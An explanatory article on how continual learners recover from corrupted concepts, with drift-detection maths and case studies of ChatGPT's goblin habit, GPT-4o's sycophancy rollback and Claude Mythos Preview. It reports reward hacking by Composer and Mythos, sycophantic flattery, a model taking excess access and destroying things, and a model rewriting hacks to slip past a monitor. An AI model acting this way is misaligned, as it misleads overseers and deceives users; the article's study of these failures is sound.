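# How learning systems recover from a corrupted concept: correction, rollback, retraining and restart

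## What a corrupted category is and what can be done about one

A continual learner is a machine-learning system whose stored knowledge keeps changing as new data or feedback arrives, either steadily or in successive updates. A corrupted category is a concept, rule or habit that such a system has learned wrongly. Later learning may build on the mistake, and many judgements that depend on it are then wrong too. The people who run the system can correct the error in place, restore an earlier copy of the system, retrain it without the data that caused the error, or discard what it has learned and start over. The best choice depends mostly on how much they know about the source of the error, which is often little.

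Most of these systems are neural networks, which store what they have learned in their weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers of language models usually change the weights in large updates before release, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, so praising an answer in a chat doesn't change them. Some products are updated much more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes Composer, a coding model that the software company Cursor retrains on its users' reactions. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours.

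### How one lesson becomes the ground for the next

What a continual learner becomes at each step depends on what it already was and on what it has just received:

state after step t = update(state after step t − 1, data of step t)

*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), expresses the same idea in terms of probability. The learner's conclusions from earlier tasks (the posterior) become its starting assumptions for the next task (the prior). In the classical form of the problem, the learner also has little or no access to its earlier data, so it cannot simply go back and check those conclusions.

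A hypothetical learner that sorts mushrooms illustrates the consequences. Each day it receives a crate of labelled mushrooms and adjusts its weights. Every 20 days its keeper saves a checkpoint, a copy of the learner's full state. For 29 days all seems well. On day 30 a careless supplier sends death caps, which are deadly, labelled as edible field mushrooms. Both kinds have a ring on the stem, and the learner learns that a ring means "edible". Over the following weeks the keeper adds the categories "good for drying", "fit for the soup mix" and "safe for beginners to pick", each defined partly by "edible". On day 90 a customer falls ill after eating the soup, and the keeper starts to look for the cause.

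The early lesson also changes how far later evidence can move the learner's belief. Suppose that after day 30 the learner has odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the ring rule, or 95%. A later observation that counts two to one against the rule lowers the odds to 9.5 to 1, which is still about 90%. The same observation would take a learner with even odds down to 33%.

### How keepers notice an error

The most direct check is a held-out test, a set of examples with known answers that the keeper never uses for training. Cursor's developers run each updated Composer through their test suites before releasing it. But a test can catch only the faults its makers thought to test for. The learner of day 30 would get full marks on a mushroom test that included no death caps.

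User complaints cover a wider range of problems and come later. Composer's users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit, while the complaint about the soup took sixty days. A complaint also shows where the damage surfaced. The sick customer complained about the soup mix and did not mention rings on stems.

Statistical alarms are the third resort. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed one that later methods still build on, the Drift Detection Method. It looks only at whether each answer turned out right or wrong. After i examples, let p be the share of wrong answers so far. That share has a standard deviation, a measure of how far chance alone would make it wander, of

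s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

As long as the data distribution doesn't change and the learner keeps learning, p should fall. The method therefore stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3·s_min.

Suppose the mushroom learner is at its best at example 400, with 10% of its answers wrong. Then s_min = √(0.1 × 0.9/400) = 0.015, so the warning level is 13% and the alarm level is 14.5%. If the learner then gets 30% of new examples wrong, its running error rate rises slowly because the 400 old answers still count. On average, the warning comes after about 32 more examples and the alarm after about 70. If the same 10% minimum came at example 4,000, the alarm level would be lower, at 11.4%, but the alarm would take about 200 more examples because the 4,000 old answers would dilute the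 new mistakes.

When the alarm goes off, the method discards the old model and trains a new one on the examples that arrived since the warning. Gama and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the correct rule changed abruptly, for instance from "small and red" to "green or circular". On that dataset, a neural network had a final error rate of 35.1% without the alarm and 0.2% with it. A perceptron, a far simpler learner, improved much less, and on some datasets its error rate was slightly higher with the alarm. On census data from a single point in time, where nothing should have changed, the alarm never went off.

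All of this requires correct answers to compare with. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) states the assumption that each new example arrives with its true label. That assumption fails in the mushroom case, because the supplier who mislabelled the death caps also provides the labels the keeper uses to score the learner. When the learner answers "edible", its answer matches the label, and the method counts it as correct. Measured error never rises, and it may well fall as the learner gets better at reproducing the supplier's mistake. If the keeper hires a competent labeller on day 85, the alarm will probably sound soon after, and its timing will point to day 85, when the labels improved, rather than day 30.

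Even with perfect labels, the method also misses a real change unless the total number of errors changes, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (2017) points out. Suppose that out of every thousand mushrooms, a learner used to reject 80 edible ones and accept 20 poisonous ones, an error rate of 10%. If it now rejects 20 edible ones and accepts 80 poisonous ones, the rate is still 10%. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a newer variant that discards outdated examples and keeps the same two thresholds. This reduces the diluting effect of a long record, but the variant still needs labels.

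### A wrong lesson or a changed world

Gama and colleagues built their alarm for a different problem, concept drift, in which what the learner learned was correct at the time but the world has since changed. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learner that first separates kittens from adult dogs and later has to separate adult cats from puppies. The labels "cat" and "dog" still apply, but the boundary between them has to change.

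The distinction matters because the two problems need opposite remedies. If a poisonous lookalike spreads into the woods on day 30, every earlier checkpoint holds an outdated rule, and the system needs the newest data to correct it. If a supplier mislabels a crate that day instead, the earlier checkpoints are useful for recovery because the newest data contain the error.

A repair designed for a category that has really changed can do harm when the new examples are mislabelled. Ashrafee and colleagues work with learners that use replay, which means storing old examples and training on them again. Their method compares, class by class, how uncertain the model is about the stored examples and about the incoming ones. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, it replaces the stored examples of that class with new ones. On four image benchmarks this did as well as training the whole model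 from scratch on newly labelled data, with orders of magnitude less labelling and computing. But if the same method is given the crate of day 30, the death caps may well look unusual beside the stored edible mushrooms. The detector would then flag the class "edible", and the method would replace good examples with poisonous ones. The keeper can't tell from the numbers alone which case she is in, so she has to inspect some of the mushrooms.

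### The four options and what each requires

**Correction in place** changes the current learner to remove the error, without returning it to an earlier state. The keeper might fine-tune the learner by training it further on a small, chosen set of examples, here death caps with the right label. She needs to know what the learner now gets wrong and what the right answer is, but not when the error began.

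Two real examples come from Composer, a model that Cursor trains by reinforcement learning. The developers score the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Composer must often call tools, for instance to read a file. The developers at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so a broken call on a task that Composer would probably fail never earned a bad score, and the model learned to produce such calls. Part of the score also came from the edits that Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, and the share of edits began to drop. Both are cases of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues report that they fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures and the second, which their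 monitoring had caught, by changing the reward. They mention no return to an earlier version. They could also identify the faulty score in each case, so diagnosis was about as easy as it can be.

Even a correct repair may leave other errors that were based on the corrupted category. The keeper can teach the learner that death caps are poisonous and still find them on the list for the soup mix. The repair is also a form of training, and new training can overwrite correct older knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

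**Rollback** returns the learner to a checkpoint or released version from before the error and resumes from there. It requires that the learner was sound before some date and that a complete copy from that time survives. Hou and colleagues describe systems that store part of what they learn outside the weights, in written memories, skill libraries and rule files. Restoring the weights of such a system while leaving these records unchanged does not return it to its earlier state.

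Rollback also requires a reason to expect a different outcome the second time. If the keeper replays days 21 to 90 unchanged, the crate from day 30 will arrive again.

**Retraining without the bad data** removes that difficulty if she can identify the bad data. She can retrain from the beginning or combine retraining with a rollback. *COPUS* (2026) recounts how the developers of PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, dealt with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps during training in the measure of how wrong a model's predictions are. Each of the roughly 20 times this happened, they went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it. When full retraining costs too much, unlearning methods try to change the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the chosen data.

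**Restart** discards what the weights have learned and trains again from their initial state, with or without the old data. It doesn't require knowing when the corruption began or having a checkpoint from before it. It is the most expensive of the four methods, and it still fails if the cause of the corruption remains in the data or the training procedure.

### When a rollback is worth trying first

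On day 90 the mushroom keeper drops every crate from the careless supplier. That supplier also delivered in the first weeks, however, so she cannot be sure that her day-20 checkpoint is clean. Going back to it and replaying the rest costs 70 days of training. A restart costs 90. Suppose that she will notice a failed rollback as soon as the replay ends, and that a restart always works. Let q be the chance that the checkpoint is clean. If she tries the rollback first, she pays 70 days for certain and another 90 with probability 1 − q. That is cheaper than an immediate restart only if

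70 + 90(1 − q) < 90, and so only if q > 70/90, or about 78%

If the checkpoint has a 90% chance of being clean, the rollback takes 79 days on average and is worth trying. At 60% it takes 106 days on average, and she should restart at once, even though the checkpoint is more likely clean than not.

Later checkpoints take less work to try, so the chance of being clean that justifies trying one falls to 56% for day 40, 33% for day 60 and 11% for day 80. But later checkpoints are also less likely to be clean, and the two effects can cancel. If the keeper has no idea when the error occurred and treats each of the 90 days as equally likely, the day-20 checkpoint has a 70 in 90 chance of predating it. That is exactly the chance required for day 20, and the same holds for every other checkpoint. So trying a saved copy first is better than restarting, on average, only if the keeper has some evidence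 that the error came late.

Engineers who run long calculations on supercomputers face a similar problem with silent errors, which are faults that corrupt data without stopping the program. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) notes that because these errors are detected late, it is often impossible to know when one occurred and which checkpoint, if any, is valid. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) point out in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* that in practice only a fixed number of checkpoints fit in memory, so late detection can leave no valid one. *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) calculates that the latest two are enough if the detection delay never exceeds the interval between checkpoints. The mushroom keeper saved a copy every 20 days and took 60 days to notice the error. If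 she had kept only her latest three copies, from days 40, 60 and 80, all of them would contain the ring rule.

One approach from that field is to verify the state before each save, so that every stored checkpoint is known to be good. For a learner, this check is only as reliable as the test it uses, and the keeper's test included no death caps. The other approach is to keep a long chain of checkpoints and work backwards through them. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) describes such a system and notes that recovery may take several tries, because restarting from a checkpoint saved after the fault brings the same error back.

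Something similar happens in the training of large language models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on a model with 375 billion weights whose developers normally responded to a loss spike by resuming from the latest checkpoint. In 40 cases they went back further, once by 4,217 steps. They resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, and got past the spikes only after rolling back to step 200,000. Each failed attempt lost little time because the spike came back within a few dozen steps, whereas a failed rollback of the mushroom learner loses ten weeks.

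The 78% rule depends on four assumptions, which the later cases test. The first is that a failed rollback is noticed at once. If the ring rule again took 60 days to make somebody ill, a failure would add 150 days on top of the replay, and the threshold would rise to about 87%, not counting the harm to customers. The second is that a restart always works, although retraining can reproduce the error when some of its cause remains. The third is that the keeper can estimate q reasonably well, and the fourth is that no correction in place would fix the problem in less time.

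### Why early errors are hard to trace

The root cause of a failure is the data, reward or event without which the failure would not have occurred. In the mushroom story, it is the crate from day 30, but root causes are usually harder to find than the story suggests.

The learner has had sixty days of other lessons since that crate, and some of them may depend on it. Some learners keep an explicit record of such dependencies. *Learning Decision Trees from Dynamic Data Streams* (Gama and Medas, 2005) describes one built from decision trees, which sort each example through a series of yes-or-no tests. The program monitors the errors at every test in the tree. When the errors at one test rise, it treats this as a sign that the test no longer fits and removes everything below it. On a standard set of changing concepts, this cut the average error from 17.2% to 12.8%. If "ring on the stem?" were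 such a test, the program could identify which later distinctions depended on it, though the monitor would still need true labels to detect a problem. Neural networks have no such record. Their lessons share the same weights, and nothing in the weights marks "fit for the soup mix" as dependent on "edible", whereas programs that record the reasons for their beliefs can follow that link.

Causes also act together, and they can be hard to trace even for loss spikes, where the failure shows within a few steps and developers can look up which data had just gone in. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that the developers of a family of chemistry models could not trace their spikes to any particular training example. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) attributes spikes to specific interactions between the data and the optimizer state, the running record that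 the training procedure uses to size its next adjustments. Its developers report that skipping the affected update and feeding the same data back in later works, which suggests that the data were harmful only at that moment. In an experiment in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), spikes returned even after the researchers skipped every batch with an extreme loss and restored an earlier optimizer state. The researchers suspect that such filtering treats a symptom and that the fault lies in the model's own state. A loss spike is a numerical breakdown and not a wrong concept, so the comparison is limited. But if engineers cannot always identify the batch that caused a spike after ten steps, they are unlikely to find it easy to identify the source of a corrupted concept after sixty days.

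The "without which" definition of a root cause can break down when a failure has several causes. Suppose two suppliers had each sent a crate of mislabelled death caps, and either crate was enough to teach the ring rule. Removing either one alone would not prevent the failure, so neither crate counts as the root cause, and a keeper who removes only one crate at a time will rule out both.

The last difficulty is that a learner's outputs may become its training data. Composer learns from reactions to its own suggestions, and its first bad habit shows how an error can remove the evidence of itself, since the developers were throwing away the examples with broken tool calls. Hou and colleagues describe a more general loop in AI agents, systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks. A wrong item fetched from memory at one step leads to a wrong action at the next, and the agent may write the result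 back into memory, where it causes later errors. In the mushroom business, say the crate of day 30 held 40 wrong labels. From day 31 the keeper saves money by letting the learner label part of each delivery, and it gets five labels a day wrong. By day 90 the records contain 300 new wrong labels, none of them from the careless supplier. If the keeper then finds the original crate's labels and deletes them, she removes fewer than one in eight of the wrong labels.

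## ChatGPT's goblins: a habit traced to one reward signal

In late 2025 users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, began to notice goblins in its metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases they reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". The habit did little harm, but it grew from one model to the next for months before OpenAI found a cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a single reward signal, one of several scores used in the model's reinforcement learning. As with the mushroom learner's wrong labels, part of the problem was that the model's own outputs had gone back into training.

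### From a first count to a suspect

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

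No evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had jumped. An answer about cleaning an oven can mention a goblin and still be correct in every detail, so a test that marks answers right or wrong will mark it right. The error-rate alarm of Gama and colleagues would not have gone off, for the same reason.

With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the increase was bigger, and OpenAI looked at where the goblins were coming from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which worked through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for a playful and wise mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and for 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives

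Nerdy: 66.7/2.5 = 26.7

all other responses: 33.3/97.5 = 0.342

and 26.7/0.342 is about 78. A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other response. OpenAI reasoned that a fashion picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. Still, the clustering doesn't show that training was at fault. The prompt asks for whimsy, and a model that had never earned a reward for a goblin might also produce more of them when told to be playful.

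OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to help compare outputs from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Keeping the task the same matters because a request for a fantasy story will produce more goblins than a request for a tax calculation, and the two may also earn different scores for unrelated reasons. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

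That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin". A playful answer is more likely to contain the word and also more likely to score well on a reward for playfulness, so the word itself may not have raised the score. OpenAI could have checked by replacing it with a neutral word and scoring the answer again, but it reports no such check. This makes little difference to how the habit grew, since training reinforces everything in a high-scoring output, including words that didn't raise the score. It matters more for the repair. If the reward favoured whimsical metaphors in general, a model that stops saying "goblin" may just switch to another creature. OpenAI did find other tic words when it looked further: "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

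A third of the goblins appeared in responses without the Nerdy prompt, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only with it. To find out why, the company tracked how often the words appeared over the course of training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same relative proportion. Suppose, for example, that goblins went from 780 to 1,560 per 100,000 Nerdy answers, and from 10 to 20 per 100,000 others. The Nerdy rate would have risen far more in absolute terms, but both would have doubled. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour.

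### How the habit reached later models

This could have happened in two ways, and OpenAI's explanation includes both. In the first, the habit spreads directly, because all the personalities share one set of weights and training that changes the model under one prompt can change it under others.

The second runs through the data. OpenAI rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often during training. Developers reuse some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. A model trained on them becomes even more likely to produce the tic. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

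This loop needs more than one repair. Suppose each round of rewarded training triples the rate of goblins, and each new model starts at the rate in its predecessor's outputs. The rate rises from 1 goblin per 10,000 answers to 3, then 9, then 27. If OpenAI removes the reward but keeps training on those outputs, the rate stops growing but stays at 27. If it filters the goblins out of the data but keeps the reward, the next model starts at 1 and training raises the rate to 3.

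Outside researchers have since studied when such a habit stays limited to the prompt it was trained under. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the goblins as one test case. The researchers fine-tuned copies of small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin", using a different system prompt for each copy, and then counted goblins under the other prompts. After training under a persona called "Playful Mentor", the goblins mostly stayed with that persona, with a rate 62 percentage points higher under the training prompt than the average under other prompts. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", they spread, and one model mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under others. The researchers explain that a model has a default persona which influences all its others, so training close to the default affects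 the others too.

On its own, the Playful Mentor result makes the direct route look less likely for OpenAI, whose reward also applied only to a playful persona. But the model's earlier training also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model goblins with no system prompt and then continued under a persona, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Even a different habit, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, spread more widely in models that had first learned to say "goblin". These results fit the data route well, because if goblin-filled examples without the Nerdy prompt were already in the fine-tuning data, later Nerdy training would have been more likely to spread the habit beyond that prompt.

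These experiments used fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning. In the same paper's one reinforcement-learning experiment, a model learned to cheat on coding problems under a "Programmer" prompt. It then cheated on 42% of problems with no system prompt and on 54% when the prompt forbade cheating. So a reward can spread a habit without reused data, but how much each route contributed in the goblin case is still unknown.

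In the same paper, the researchers tested a way to keep a habit from spreading. While training a model under one prompt, they penalised it whenever its behaviour under the default prompt moved away from the original model's. In the "helpful assistant" example, this cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. In the coding experiment, it reduced cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt and kept most of the gain in accuracy. A developer could use the penalty without knowing which habit was about to spread, which is an advantage over everything OpenAI did after the goblins had spread. Nobody has reported trying it on a model of ChatGPT's size.

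### Four remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, soon after launching GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed the goblin habit, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt.

| Remedy | What it acted on | What it left unchanged |
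|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | The prompt that produced most of the goblins | The weights of GPT-5.4 |
| Removing the reward that favoured creature words | The scoring of outputs in later training | Models already trained, and examples already in the data |
| Filtering out data with creature words | The examples that later models imitate | Models already trained, and whimsy in other words |
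| Adding an instruction in Codex | What GPT-5.5 reads before a coding task | The weights of GPT-5.5 |

The first remedy, retiring the Nerdy personality, greatly reduced the number of goblins but didn't change what the model had learned. If former Nerdy users then got goblins at the same rate as everyone else, the total would fall to about 34% of its old level (33.3/0.975). OpenAI reports a drop in GPT-5.4 at that point and attributes it to the retirement. Someone watching only the total could have thought the habit was cured, but GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, had a higher goblin rate than GPT-5.4 even when OpenAI left Nerdy out of the comparison.

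The instruction was a stopgap of another kind. It told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, five other named creatures or any other animal unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* notes that it appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI could add the instruction quickly, without a training run and without knowing where the habit came from. But it works only where the model reads it. For users who wanted the creatures back, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with every line mentioning goblins removed from its instructions. Gizmodo also describes chat logs posted by a Google employee, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 through a separate program, OpenClaw, used "goblin" several times in one day. This is a single anecdote, but it's what one would expect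 if the habit was still in the weights.

OpenAI does not report rolling back to an earlier version, although it had restored an older GPT-4o in 2025 after a bad update. A rollback would have been hard to justify. The company says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, so it was unclear how far back to go. Users would also have lost several generations of improvements in order to remove a verbal habit.

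It is hard to say whether the repair worked in later models. The models after GPT-5.5 were the first that could benefit fully from the removed reward and the filtered data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 models would replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, but OpenAI appears to have published no goblin count for these or any later models. The last published trend, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, was upward.

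### How strong is the case against the reward?

OpenAI does not report a direct test of whether the Nerdy reward was the root cause. That test would be to train the same model twice from the same starting point, once with that reward and once without it, and count the mentions of goblins in each model's output.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this kind on much smaller models. A student model wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge model's scores served as its reward. The judge preferred a particular animal, in some runs because its prompt said that it loved elephants. For each run, the researchers trained a second copy of the student under a judge that preferred a different animal. In 17 of the 46 valid versions of the experiment, the student's own preferences shifted measurably towards its judge's favourite. The shifts were small,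 typically a change of a few per cent in how likely the student was to name one animal relative to the other. In two of those 17 versions, Kim and Choi then removed only the part of the scores on which the two judges differed. The students still trained, but the shift disappeared. This is strong evidence that the difference in reward caused it.

OpenAI's evidence is weaker than that, though still good. The audit shows that the Nerdy reward favoured outputs with creature words, and the counts show that the habit grew during the training in which OpenAI used that reward. The parallel rise without the Nerdy prompt is more ambiguous. It could have come from transfer from Nerdy, or from anything that encouraged goblins under every prompt, such as fine-tuning data that already contained them. The model might also have developed a milder version of the habit without the reward, which OpenAI describes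 as one of many small incentives that shape a model. A later model free of goblins wouldn't show whether the reward caused the habit, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, and filtering would reduce the goblins whatever their cause.

This evidence was probably enough for OpenAI to decide to remove the reward. Even if the reward had not caused the habit, removing it would have done little harm, because the company was retiring the personality anyway. A developer about to discard months of training because of a diagnosis has reason to ask for stronger evidence.

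### The advantage of a rare word

"Goblin" is rare in ordinary answers, so even a modest increase stands out, and a computer can count the word without anyone judging whether an answer is right. OpenAI could search for it in users' conversations, training outputs and fine-tuning data, and trace the habit from one to the next. The mushroom keeper can't find her learner's errors by searching for a word, because it writes "edible" on both good mushrooms and death caps.

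The word was much less useful to people without access to those records. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong forum post written before outsiders knew the cause, reports an hour of experiments on five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. It didn't mention a goblin in any of ten conversations about fantasy and adventure. The post concluded that the evidence counted against a training artefact and somewhat favoured a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out. The tests were reasonable, but a model that often uses goblins in metaphors won't necessarily name one when asked for an animal. OpenAI could count uses of the word in real conversations and see the reward scores.

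The creature words were easy to search for, which may also have narrowed the investigation. Users had first complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. In its published explanation, OpenAI traced the creature words but didn't say what became of that complaint. Overfamiliarity, like many faults, has no single word to count or filter. When Anthropic looked for the origin of one such fault in Claude Mythos 5, it found no single cause. Kim and Choi's experiments are an extreme case. Their rules kept the animals' names out of the students' lists, so a search for "elephant" would have found nothing. The judges' preferences showed up only in which letters the invented words contained or how large the numbers were.

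## Returning to an earlier version: GPT-4o and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI repaired the goblin habit without returning to an older model, but about a year earlier it had dealt with a more harmful habit by returning to one. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

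### GPT-4o: a rollback without a diagnosis

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect without changing the weights. On Monday 28 April it began rolling back fully to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

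The update had passed most of its checks. Before a release, OpenAI runs offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users rather than flattery of ordinary ones. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares a small group's reactions to the new model with reactions to the old one, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

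The A/B test was weak here because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the model's training as a new reward signal. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter and then does well in a test that counts such ratings.

The warning came from expert testers, employees who talk with each new model before its release. Some said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good test scores and satisfied users. It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

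OpenAI's early assessment was that a combination of changes had caused the fault, rather than any single one. The company develops many small adjustments separately, tests each one and then combines them into one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

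As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 10 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 4 points towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 6 points with one change and by 2 with two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 2 points, and training starts to favour it. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem. Testing every combination would, but ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, and each combination needs its own training run.

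In this example, removing any one of the three changes would have prevented the failure, so all three meet the definition of a root cause. In the example of the two mushroom suppliers, neither crate met the definition, because each was enough to teach the wrong rule without the other. An engineer who removes one change at a time may therefore find several root causes or none, depending on how the causes combine.

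To roll back the update, OpenAI needed to know only that the fault had arrived with it and that the previous version still existed. The company was still revising its explanation of the cause after the rollback. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said that OpenAI was still testing fixes. The longer account of 2 May attributed the fault to a combination of changes, but still called this an early assessment.

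Because OpenAI acted without a diagnosis, it had to withdraw the whole update. This removed the flattery, but also any improvements from the work on memory and recent data. To keep those improvements, OpenAI would have had to work out which changes to remove or how to rebalance them, while hundreds of millions of people went on using a model that encouraged their impulses. The loss was small because the update was only days old.

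GPT-4o was still somewhat sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI had been discussing that risk in the model for some time, and described the restored version only as "more balanced". Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could also have pushed the next update towards sycophancy. OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

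### Three days of Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic similarly returned to an earlier version of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it later released to a limited group of partners. The model was in the middle of training, learning by reinforcement learning in a large collection of environments. Each environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the code that scores the attempt.

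Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two habits that appeared in this run. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had carried this habit over from environments whose prompts did mention one. It also kept earning a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats. An answer that hedges everything may look candid to whoever scores it, but it is less useful to a reader who wants to know which doubts are real.

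Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint that predated both habits, and changed the environments so the model wouldn't learn them again.

The second change was necessary because the checkpoint restored only the model. In reinforcement learning the model produces new attempts each time, but the environments and their scoring rules stay the same. Anthropic therefore had no bad batch of data to leave out, unlike the mushroom keeper, who could leave out the bad crate. If caveats had still raised the honesty score, the restored model would probably have learned to add them again within days.

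Changing the environments without the rollback might also have failed. If Anthropic had only removed the mentions of a reviewer, the model would no longer have been encouraged to write the notes. But it already wrote them on unrelated tasks, where nothing would necessarily have penalised it, so the habit could have lasted a long time. Anthropic doesn't report trying this, so we can only guess how long.

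The rollback discarded little training because Anthropic noticed the habits early. If the run had lasted 30 days by then, to take an illustrative figure, the cost rule would have justified going back three days even with a 10% chance that the checkpoint was clean. Anthropic began building tools to monitor undesirable habits around the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model whose reward hacking it had detected only late in training.

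Those tools also have gaps. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports a test on a set of realistic reward hacks, in which a key part of the monitoring flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough to count as a severe problem. In one that it missed, a model gave a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. In a second test, Mythos Preview could repeatedly rewrite transcripts of reliably detected hacks and read the monitor's reasoning between attempts, and about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold. Anthropic calls this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. But the first test alone implies that some bad habits can persist because nobody notices them and so nobody sees a reason to roll the model back.

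Anthropic treated another fault in Mythos Preview differently, correcting it in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the model's first internal use to 24 February. Employees then found that an early version sometimes took reckless actions to finish a job, such as giving itself more access than it was allowed or destroying things while cleaning up. Anthropic added training environments that provoked such actions and penalised them. Some environments began with the misstep already made, so that the model would learn to admit it and avoid making things worse.

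A rollback would have been a poor choice for this fault. Anthropic believes that an important cause was that training had included too few situations of this kind. If so, no earlier checkpoint would have behaved better, because rolling back only removes training and the model needed more. Anthropic also thinks that errors in the environments may have contributed, and it was repairing those separately.

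Anthropic keeps three sets of situations separate so that this repair doesn't distort its measurements. It finds a fault through monitoring and audits, recreates it in a small fixed test to compare possible repairs, and takes the training examples for the repair from a third source. If the examples resembled the audit, the model could learn to behave well only in the audit. For the reckless actions, Anthropic was even stricter and developed the new environments without checking them against any test.

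### When data and state are jointly responsible

In the Mythos Preview case, Anthropic changed both the model's state and what it would be trained on next. Google had done the same with PaLM, its 2022 large language model, by rolling back to before each loss spike and skipping some of the training data. This worked, but its success doesn't establish that the skipped data was bad.

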